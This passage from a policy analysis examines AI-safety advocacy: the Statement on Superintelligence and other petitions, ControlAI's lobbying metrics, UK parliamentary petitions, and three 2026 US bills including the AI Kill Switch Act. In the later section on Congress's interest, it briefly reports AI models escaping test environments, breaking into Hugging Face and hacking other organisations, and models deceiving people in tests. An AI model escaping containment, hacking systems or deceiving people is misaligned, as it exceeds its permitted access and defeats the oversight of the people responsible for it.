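| Preemption in the defence bill | Leaders and negotiators in both chambers, with 60 votes in the Senate | Republicans dropped it on December 2, 2025 |
| Executive order | The president | Trump signed it on December 11, 2025 |
| Blackburn's draft | Both chambers and the president | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Both chambers and the president | Sponsors replaced it with the FRONTIER Act |
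| FRONTIER Act | Both chambers and the president | Introduced on July 23, 2026; no House vote by mid-September |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Both chambers and the president | No published text by mid-September 2026 |

When a proposal needs many people's agreement, opponents can stop it at many points, and a few calls to a wavering member could help at any of them. This also works against supporters of a new federal law such as the FRONTIER Act, who need two committees, the House, 60 senators and the president all to accept it. An opponent needs only one of them to refuse or run out of time. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to start again.

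## The Statement on Superintelligence and other mass petitions

People who called Congress about preemption asked particular lawmakers to accept or reject a particular proposal, but some of the largest petitions on AI have no such target. The best-known early one is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published on March 22, 2023. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to pause.

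Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* lists 31,810 signatures for the pause letter, slightly fewer than the 34,378 on the institute's earlier letter about autonomous weapons. Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak both signed. The laboratories did not pause, and because the request was so precise, its failure was clear by that autumn. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that later systems were substantially more powerful than the original GPT-4. Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, within months of the letter.

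In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. The center wanted to establish a consensus about the risk and proposed no policy.

### The 2025 Statement

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, released on October 22, 2025, falls between the two. It asks for a policy, "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", but sets no date. The prohibition would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers would build superintelligence safely and controllably.

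Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) led with the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Steve Bannon and Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and five Nobel laureates. Bannon had already had unlikely allies in the fight over the moratorium.

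Some employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed, but most of their bosses did not. People Matters, a business news site, notes that Musk and other executives who had said superintelligence was close did not sign. Musk had signed the 2023 letter, before he ran an AI company.

### How many people signed

The early totals come from four sources: the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*; Turning Point USA, a conservative group; the blog thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*; and the Center for AI Safety. Two later totals come from the institute's websites and differ by a factor of nearly two. One is on the petition's page, *Statement on Superintelligence*, and the other is in a list of the institute's open letters.

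| Date | Signatures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 22, 2025 | Over 15,000 | Future of Life Institute, newsletter |
| Within about a week | Over 29,000 | Turning Point USA |
| Within about a week | 32,214 | thezvi |
| Late October | Over 50,000 | Center for AI Safety |
| About October 31 | Almost 65,000 | Future of Life Institute, newsletter |
| Undated, probably November | 71,390 | Future of Life Institute, petition page |
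| Probably by March 2026 | 134,015 | Future of Life Institute, list of letters |

134,015 is almost certainly the later count. The lower figure is only slightly above the newsletter's, so it probably dates from soon after the newsletter. But 134,015 doesn't seem to be a live total either, because the Future of Life Institute showed the same number before it added a declaration from March 2026 to the list. The true total by December 2026 may well be higher.

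The institute doesn't explain the extra 62,625 signatures. They could be ordinary growth, since they average about 500 a day over four months and the Statement gained several thousand a day in its first week. Some may also have come from partner organisations. The 71,390 included 5,000 from the same petition on the website of Ekō, a campaigning group, and the institute has not said how many of the 134,015 came from there.

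The Future of Life Institute says it checks every signature it publishes on its open letters. Signers confirm an email address, filters remove spam and duplicates, and a staff member reviews the names. The institute marks a signature as "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the person or can link to a public declaration of support. This step matters most for famous people, whom others might impersonate. It's less clear who checks the names from Ekō. In *Statement on Superintelligence*, a forum post from launch day, plex (2025) guessed that the checks there were lighter. Even if all 5,000 of those names were false, the total of 71,390 would fall by only 7 percent.

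The institute does not appear to have published signers by country or district. If all 134,015 were Americans, the average House member would have about 308 of them as constituents. The real average must be lower because the campaign was international from the start, but nobody outside the institute can say by how much.

### A statement with no recipient

Signing the Statement does not send anything to the signer's representative. Even if the organisers delivered the names, staff would have no bill to file them under. The joint petition against the moratorium had fewer than half as many signers, but it asked the Senate to remove a provision that senators were about to vote on.

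The organisers set out to show how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, not to prompt messages to lawmakers. Their web page says the text "aims to create common knowledge" of this opposition, meaning that people know about it and also know that everyone else does. A researcher who privately worries about superintelligence may keep quiet for fear of seeming eccentric, but may speak up on learning that Hinton, Bengio and thousands of others have publicly said the same thing. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, told reporters he wanted the Statement to be "social permission for people to talk about it" and hoped it would lead to international cooperation.

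David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee in early 2026 that for most of his time in the field, human extinction was a taboo subject and researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers.

The campaign's toolkit, *Sign the Statement on Superintelligence*, offers supporters posts to share on social media and a template to which organisations can add their logo. Sharing a post can make opposition more visible, but it doesn't show lawmakers which voters care.

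The poll that the institute released with the Statement measures public opinion much better than the signature count does. In it, 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 73 percent wanted robust regulation. Only 5 percent supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed from this that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which goes too far, because people who did not choose the status quo may have been undecided. The 64 percent majority is still striking, though an organisation that wants a ban commissioned the question.

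### Objections and replies

The policy analyst Dean Ball and others objected that the Statement gives no details of how a moratorium would work and that one would be very difficult to implement, the Center for AI Safety reports. Nobody has specified who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or whether buy-in requires a poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature. The petition's page defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the launch release uses "most". A system that outperformed all humans on 70 percent of tasks would therefore be banned only under the release's definition.

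Scott Alexander, who writes *Astral Codex Ten*, replied that statements of consensus motivate people to work out the details. Similarly, *thezvi* argued that a statement does not have to request a concrete policy. Russell instead defended the Statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers consider dangerous. That position is reasonable, but the text uses the word "prohibition", so Russell was defending something milder than what he had signed.

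Alexander's argument is the strongest of these, because the statement's vagueness allowed so many different people to sign. thezvi notes that Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of stopping superintelligence, would have written a different text but signed anyway to avoid quarrelling over small differences. A more detailed statement would have lost signatures. When Krueger spoke to the Canadian committee, he said that one simple way to stop superintelligence would be to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, although he thought there might be cheaper ways. Many people who would sign a sentence about safety and public consent would presumably refuse to sign that proposal. But because the statement is so broad, a legislator can't infer from the list which bill Bannon, Rice and Prince Harry would all support, or whether one exists.

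The signatories include several of the world's most cited AI researchers as well as celebrities. The complaint that an actor or a duke has no special knowledge of AI therefore has some force against the news coverage, but less against the list itself. The researchers' support is good evidence that the concern is respectable, but weaker evidence that most AI researchers share it, because the organisers did not survey the field. Without the celebrities, the launch would probably have received less attention from television and newspapers.

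Finally, signing takes very little effort. Congressional staff told Henderson and colleagues that they discount letters with similar wording, and 134,015 signatures on one text are an extreme case. The discount should be smaller for signers who take a risk, such as an AI company employee who may annoy their employer by publicly asking for a prohibition on the company's stated goal. Members of the public who enter a name and email address take no such risk, so the mass of signatures adds little to what the first few hundred established.

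### Traces in legislatures

The Statement appears most clearly in legislation in Senator Bernie Sanders's March 2026 draft, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Bills often open with findings, which explain why Congress is acting but impose no duties. This draft's findings list 16 warnings and proposals from people in technology, the last of which quotes the Statement's demand almost in full. It credits Hinton, Bengio and "other technology leaders" but does not give the number of signatures. The draft would stop the construction of AI data centres, a policy the Statement does not mention.

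The same findings quote the 2023 letter at much greater length and credit it to "more than 1,000" business leaders, scientists and researchers, about 3 percent of the people who eventually signed. Sanders also cited the letter in a post on X, complaining that Congress had done nothing since 1,000 experts signed it, according to Kashmir Reader's *Bernie Sanders quotes world’s biggest AI scientists to warn everyone on AI*. In both cases he used the letters as expert testimony and ignored the mass of signatures. Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which announced the bill in September 2026, cites security failures at AI companies and does not mention the Statement.

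Few if any serving members of Congress seem to have signed. thezvi includes Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, in a list of comments by signers. But Beyer's comment urges policymakers to consider the danger "raised by these leading thinkers", which sounds more like praise from someone who hadn't signed. The institute's newsletter mentions seven former members of Congress and no current ones, though the institute would have had good reason to mention Beyer if he had signed.

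The Statement reached Canada's Parliament through its organiser, Aguirre, who described it to a House of Commons committee in early 2026, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*. He told members that hundreds of experts, company employees, politicians and religious leaders had signed, but he too left out the total number of signatories. He recommended that Canada prohibit superintelligence on the same two conditions. The first member to question him asked what minimum safeguards companies should meet before deploying advanced models. Aguirre proposed independent testing, which a single country could adopt much more easily than a prohibition.

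The British record has more discussion of a prohibition but less of the Statement. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate on January 8, 2026, mentioned ControlAI, a nonprofit whose campaign for a ban had the support of more than 100 parliamentarians. The briefing did not mention the Statement. In Westminster Brief's transcript, Lord Fairfax, who opened the debate, thanks ControlAI for helping with his speech, and another peer thanks its advisers for briefings. Several peers cite the 2023 sentence on extinction, and one cites the letter asking for a pause.

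In another Lords debate three weeks later, a peer called for a prohibition in terms close to the Statement's. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records the peer asking for it to last until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". But the peer attributed these conditions to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal by more than 300 prominent figures. The Statement's wording had apparently spread without credit, which would suit organisers who want people to talk about the subject but makes the Statement's influence hard to trace. The government was not persuaded. Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, reports that the minister answered the request for an international moratorium by saying that Britain would best protect itself by becoming a leader in developing and using AI.

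By September 2026 the heads of the four leading AI companies were publicly calling for a slowdown, according to Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, the website of a newer petition. The Statement may have made it easier for them to do so, but recent security incidents and rapid progress in AI are more obvious reasons, and nothing in the public record connects the companies' change of position to the signatures.

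### Petitions that do have a recipient

The British Parliament runs an official petition website, where each petition stays open for six months. The government must respond to a petition that gets 10,000 signatures, and Parliament considers it for debate at 100,000. The site also records signatures by constituency, so a member of Parliament can see how many local people have signed. With 650 constituencies, 10,000 signatures is an average of about 15 per constituency.

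At least two AI petitions have passed the first threshold, which guarantees a government response. One was the petition on creators' rights that drew a promise of further work in August 2026. The other, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Ban the use of AI for image, video and audio creation* (2025), had 12,846 signatures at one count. The government replied in February 2026 that it had no plans for such a ban, because it would deny people and the economy the benefits of AI. It pointed to existing laws and to a ban it had already announced on tools that turn photographs of real people into fake nude images. There is no sign that the petition changed the policy.

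Petitions closer to the Statement's subject have done far worse:

- Woolley, in *Seek a global ban on superintelligence*, asked the government to pursue an international agreement. It had 63 signatures in June 2026, about halfway through its six months.
- Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations* closed with 85.
- Asplen-Taylor (2026), in *Government to support the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*, named an actual bill and had 32 at one count.
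- A petition to ban all use of AI in Britain closed in August 2026 with 868, according to UK Parliament.

Woolley's request was much like the Statement's, so the difference between 63 signatures and 134,015 can't reflect public opinion. The likely explanation is promotion, since the Statement had Nobel laureates, a duke and worldwide news coverage on its first day, while most petitions on the parliamentary site rely on their creators to find signers. Petitions on other subjects have passed 100,000 signatures on that site, including one to end testing on animals, so a well-promoted campaign could reach the second threshold.

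The official site also requires petitioners to be specific. In March 2026, the UK Parliament rejected a petition about AI risks because staff weren't sure what its creator wanted the government or Parliament to do. The Statement might have been rejected for the same reason, since it doesn't specify who should impose the prohibition.

The US Congress has no equivalent site, but private services try to do a similar job. One of them, Resistbot, lets people sign a letter by text message and sends it to Congress. In September 2026, its petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* had 1,893 signers, and *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, addressed to the Senate, had 645. If the larger petition's signers were spread evenly, each House district would have about four, or one constituent in 175,000, compared with about one in a thousand in the New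 Hampshire experiment.

A petition to a government can also rely on who signs it. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter, lists 1,171 employees of leading AI companies as signers, including the chief scientist of OpenAI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. One signer, John Schulman, said the letter would help establish "common knowledge", the same reason the Statement's organisers had given. But this letter also had a named recipient and a request the government could grant without first banning anything. For an official deciding what to do next, it is probably more useful than a hundred times as many signatures from the general public.

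Team Human tries to reach a mass audience and deliver signatures to lawmakers. Its backers are online video creators who together claim more than 300 million subscribers, a total that includes many people more than once and does not measure signatures. The pledge calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. Unlike the Statement, it asks for a postcode so that organisers can send each signature to the signer's representative. The Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the autumn of 2026. Neither group appears to have published a total or confirmed the delivery.

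## Messages to lawmakers on superintelligence, shutdown and data-centre bills

Unlike the Statement on Superintelligence, some campaigns on the subject send messages to lawmakers. ControlAI, a nonprofit whose staff brief British parliamentarians on the risk of human extinction from AI, runs the largest known one. By June 2026 it had helped supporters send more than 195,000 messages. It has also estimated how many politicians its emails won over in Britain, which almost no other AI campaign has attempted. In the United States, supporters sent most of their messages before Congress had a bill to ban superintelligence.

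### ControlAI's message counts

ControlAI offers online tools for contacting lawmakers and has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter in Britain and the rest in the United States. In a progress report covering December 2024 to January 2026, Andrea (2026), of ControlAI, counts over 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers from over 30,000 people, or about five each. The average sender probably wrote only once or twice, since a single web form in the United States often sends three messages.

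ControlAI counts people and messages separately, which few campaigns do, and this makes its total much easier to interpret. It doesn't give the share of form messages or the number of people by district.

By June 2026, ControlAI had published a higher total of over 195,000 messages on its page about its American work, and it does not appear to have published a newer one. It isn't clear whether this total includes British emails. If both totals cover both countries, supporters sent about 35,000 messages in four months, or roughly 2,000 a week, somewhat slower than the average up to January. At the earlier rate of about 5.3 messages per person, 195,000 messages would come from about 37,000 people.

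If all 195,000 messages had gone to Congress, each of the 535 voting members would have received about 364. The total is 0.24 percent of the 81 million communications that Noveck says Congress gets in a year, and ControlAI's supporters took more than a year to send that many. The 81 million figure is rough, but the House's own count of campaign mail also suggests that the share is small. An average House office gets about 1,750 campaign messages a week, so 364 is little more than one working day's worth.

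The number of people is small too. If the 37,000 were all American and spread evenly across the country, each House member would have heard from about 85 constituents, or one in 9,000. In Bergan's New Hampshire experiment, about one constituent in 1,000 wrote.

ControlAI's American supporters also lacked a bill to promote. They urged lawmakers to back legislation prohibiting the development of superintelligence, but Congress doesn't seem to have had such a bill until September 2026. Before then, a sympathetic member could have made a speech or started drafting a bill, but could not have cosponsored one. Henderson and colleagues found that constituents can influence which issues members take up, so the messages may still have had an effect, but the lack of a bill makes it very hard to detect.

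### Emails and meetings in Britain

The evidence from Britain is more detailed because ControlAI asked politicians there to sign a statement and tracked when they signed. lgonza and a co-author assessed the results up to May 5, 2026, and compared them with eight other British campaigns.

The two declare a potential conflict of interest. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. The assessment concludes that more money for ControlAI's work with lawmakers would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence. That conclusion warrants more skepticism than the raw counts, some of which outsiders could check.

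By May 5, 125 politicians had signed ControlAI's statement. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. The statement describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. It does not call for the ban that ControlAI wants, so signing it does not commit a politician to vote for one.

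British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails, and the assessment estimates that these alone won about 5 to 10 signatories, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Most of the emailing began only in the second half of 2025, when recruitment was well under way, so it can't explain most of the signatures.

Meetings had a much higher success rate. ControlAI's staff held more than 160, online or in person, and about 48.5 percent of the politicians they briefed then signed. This rate excludes politicians who already supported the campaign, those who signed without a meeting, and those who signed in person before the meeting started.

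These exclusions are sensible, because a briefing can't have persuaded a politician who had already agreed. Dividing 125 signatories by 160 meetings would have given a misleading 78 percent. But the 48.5 percent rate doesn't measure how a typical member of Parliament (MP) would respond. ControlAI wrote to politicians who had never heard of it, and those who agreed to talk about human extinction were probably more open to the idea than those who ignored the invitation.

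The figures also don't account for all 125 signatories. If each of the 160 meetings involved one new politician, a 48.5 percent rate would produce about 78 signatories. Adding 5 to 10 from constituents' emails leaves about 40 unexplained. Some may have signed after an email from ControlAI's staff, and others just before their meetings. There may also have been more eligible politicians than meetings. Meetings therefore account for most of the signatures, but perhaps closer to 60 percent than 100.

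The effects of emails and meetings are also hard to separate. An MP who gets 15 emails from constituents may be more willing to accept ControlAI's invitation, and any signature would then be attributed only to the meeting. An MP who signed after receiving emails might also have signed without them. ControlAI could test the emails' effect by randomly choosing half of the MPs it has yet to meet, asking supporters to email only those, and then inviting all of the MPs to meetings. With several hundred MPs still to recruit, this would be a larger experiment than either of Bergan's.

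Emails compare better with meetings when measured by time. Three advisers working for 16 months put in roughly 7,000 hours, or about 60 hours for each signatory the emails did not win. If an email takes a supporter one to five minutes, the 10,000 emails took about 170 to 830 hours, or 17 to 170 hours per signatory, a range that includes the figure for meetings. The advisers also spent time on debates and amendments, so the 60-hour figure overstates how long the meetings took. Meetings seem far more effective per contact, but either method could be more effective per hour.

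The assessment ranks ControlAI's recruitment at or near the fastest in its comparison. That ranking depends on counting peers and members of the devolved legislatures as well as MPs, and the order changes if only MPs are counted.

| Campaign | Main method | MPs who signed | Period | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Briefings by staff | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | Pressure from constituents | 192 | About 5.5 years | About 35 |
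| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | Public pressure | 87 | About 12 months | About 87 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | Mass letter-writing and a coalition | 412 | 3.5 years | About 118 |

ControlAI had the hardest subject of the four campaigns, because few politicians had heard of superintelligence in December 2024. Parliament had already declared a climate emergency when Zero Hour started, and most voters already wanted a referendum when the People's Pledge started.

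The Big Ask is the best example of mass letter-writing that worked. Friends of the Earth launched it in May 2005 with the musician Thom Yorke, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs. An early day motion, a formal way for MPs to record an opinion, was signed by 412 MPs, or 64 percent of the Commons. The government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and it became law in November 2008.

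On average, about 310 people wrote to each MP during the Big Ask. ControlAI's 10,000 emails come to at most about 15 per MP, assuming none went to peers. The Big Ask also had more than 100 organisations behind it, 10 to 20 staff working on Parliament, and a public that broadly accepted climate change, so the totals don't show how much the letters added. Signing an early day motion also commits an MP to little. The Big Ask was one of eight campaigns chosen for the assessment partly because they were well known and relatively successful, so the comparison leaves out letter-writing campaigns that failed.

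Two debates in the House of Lords followed the sign-ups to ControlAI's campaign. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, and 11 cosponsors proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not considered the amendment when the assessment appeared.

Ministers, who control most British legislation, heard mainly from companies. The assessment counts at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry or its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

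### Three American bills

In the United States, three bills of 2026 gave callers something specific to request. They differ in how much they would stop.

Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. Lieu's office explains in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. They would also have to report incidents and preserve records of them. The secretary of homeland security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that could cause catastrophic harm. U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9917.

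The Kill Switch Act would let companies keep building more capable models, which helps explain its range of supporters. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that developers who can shut down their agents will "ship faster" because customers will trust them. Connor Leahy, who runs ControlAI's American work, called the bill a step in the right direction but said more work was needed on the risk of extinction.

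The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, presented it on September 23. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval to release a model to the public.

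The bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs, such as the capacity to deceive humans or modify their own functions. This could be its broadest provision, since some existing models already deceive people in tests. Casar acknowledged another objection, that a pause at home makes little sense without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department to pursue one. The Alliance for Secure AI, which backs the Kill Switch Act, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

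The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which grew out of the draft Sanders published in March, would pause the construction and expansion of AI data centres until Congress passes safeguards. Its supporters tend to write about electricity bills, water and public subsidies. ControlAI does not support data-centre moratoriums, because it thinks they don't address the risk of extinction. It also argues that nobody should build superintelligence in any country, and a pause on American construction would not bind developers abroad.

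An office that files all its AI mail under one heading would group together people who want different things. A constituent who wants a pause on a local data centre, for example, might have no view on a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

### Calls and signatures on the three bills

The calling app 5 Calls has two relevant scripts. ControlAI supplied the text for one of them, *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, in which callers ask their representative to cosponsor H.R. 9917 so that companies can regain control of their technology in an emergency. According to the script's introduction, the bill would also require testing before deployment. Lieu's summary doesn't mention this requirement, so a caller who stresses testing might confuse the staff member who answers.

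In the other script, 5 Calls' *Demand Federal Regulation of AI*, callers choose one to three of six requests. The list includes the superintelligence ban, the Kill Switch Act, oversight of data centres' use of land, water and energy, and a congressional committee on AI, but not the data-centre moratorium. The 41 possible combinations may make the calls sound less scripted, but they also make it harder to count calls for or against any one bill.

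Neither page shows how many people called. 5 Calls evidently counts calls by topic, because the press reported its totals for one week in May 2025. In the second half of September 2026, it listed both AI scripts among the dozen issues it most wanted people to call about. By early November, the general script was still on the shorter list in 5 Calls' *Constituent Services*, but the Kill Switch Act script was not. The list may reflect the organisers' priorities more than the number of calls.

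The petition service Resistbot does publish signature counts.

| Request | Opened | Signers | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the AI Data Center Moratorium Act | June 25 | 1,410 | August 24 |
| Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Not given | 1,893 | September |
| Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI, to the Senate | Not given | 645 | September |
| Support both the moratorium and the ban | October 26 | 86 | October 26 |

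The Resistbot petition *Support the AI Data Center Moratorium Act Now* gained about 24 signers a day in its first two months, for a total of about three per House district. Anyone can pay Resistbot about six cents per person to text a petition to potential signers, so a petition's total partly depends on how much supporters spent on promotion.

Resistbot's October petition, *No More Blank Checks for AI*, is more useful to an office than most because a staff member could act on it without working out what the sender wanted. It gives the bill numbers (H.R. 9442 for the moratorium, and H.R. 10538 and S. 5493 for the ban), asks members to cosponsor, and notes that the current Congress ends on January 3.

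Nearly all these appeals ask for cosponsors, so the obvious test of their effect is whether members signed on soon after their constituents wrote. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for any of the three bills. A useful one would need the date each member signed on, which Congress already records, and the number of messages from that member's own constituents, which Resistbot and 5 Calls could presumably provide.

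None of the three bills appears to have reached a floor vote by early December 2026, with about a month left before they expire.

### Whether mail explains Congress's new interest

Members of Congress paid more attention to AI in the second half of 2026. Their mail on the subject very likely increased too, but no lawmaker or aide seems to have said so publicly or given a figure. Lawmakers mostly attributed their increased attention to security incidents and warnings from inside the industry.

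In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rep. Ted Lieu introduced the Kill Switch Act with Moran the same month, and their announcement cites the break-in as a problem the bill addresses. The announcement also mentions a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI down, but it doesn't mention any calls or letters. In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from his office, Lieu again gives unauthorised hacks as the reason for urgency.

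Lieu also needed little persuading. According to lgonza, he was the only sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on extinction risk before ControlAI began its campaign. Constituents may have done more to interest Moran or later cosponsors, but there is no public evidence of this.

Rep. Greg Casar's office published a letter asking Speaker Mike Johnson for immediate hearings after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta announced that their models had escaped tests and hacked other organisations. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, which would set up a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. They wrote that attacks by groups of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger.

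In early September, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI went public with fears about existential risk. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that several new bipartisan efforts appeared within a week and that the warnings revived interest in existing bills. Solender also notes that the parties now cooperate most often in crises, as they did after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. ControlAI's supporters had been writing to lawmakers for more than a year without any comparable burst of activity.

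The timing suggests that the incidents and warnings had more influence than the messages, though the messages may have played a smaller role. An aide who had already read 85 emails about losing control of AI might have recognised the importance of the break-in sooner. By March, ControlAI had also briefed staff in more than 90 congressional offices, which seems more likely to have prepared them than the emails. If either effect was large, members who had received more messages or briefings should have cosponsored the Kill Switch Act sooner than similar members who had received fewer.

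Even that pattern would be hard to interpret, because callers and lawmakers were responding to the same events. 5 Calls' introduction to the Kill Switch script opens with the July break-in, and its general script cites warnings from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. A district with many technology workers might also produce both more callers and a representative who already cares about AI. Calls and cosponsors would then rise together even if the calls influenced no member.

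The elections gave members running again a reason to take a position on AI even if no one wrote to them, and IAPP expected lawmakers in both parties to keep AI near the top of the agenda through the autumn. But the campaign also took members away from Washington. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some House Democrats wanted to delay the September recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards. Johnson had signalled that the House would not act before the recess, which lasted until after Election Day. Someone who called in October could still persuade a member to cosponsor a bill, but the House would not vote on it before the election.

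Johnson did not want to hold one anyway. He said AI companies "can self-regulate" and argued that a moratorium on development would make the United States lose its lead over China. Trump called the fears a hoax. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported on September 15 that no AI safety bill seemed to have a critical mass of support. Several senators said Republicans did not discuss AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day, a week after the employees' warnings. It is therefore hard to argue that constituents' messages had made AI urgent for the Senate's majority.

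Only one AI measure had a plausible chance of passing before the elections, and it concerned electricity bills. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) describes it as relatively toothless. It was probably the Ratepayer Protection Act, which, according to 5 Calls, would only ask state regulators to consider making data centres pay their own grid costs. Electricity prices affect voters in every district, including those who have never written to Congress about AI.

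Democrats won the House in November, which may matter more to the three bills than anything callers did in the autumn. Lieu had privately urged Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they won. From January, callers who support the bills will no longer need Johnson to schedule a House vote, although Trump could still veto any bill that passes.
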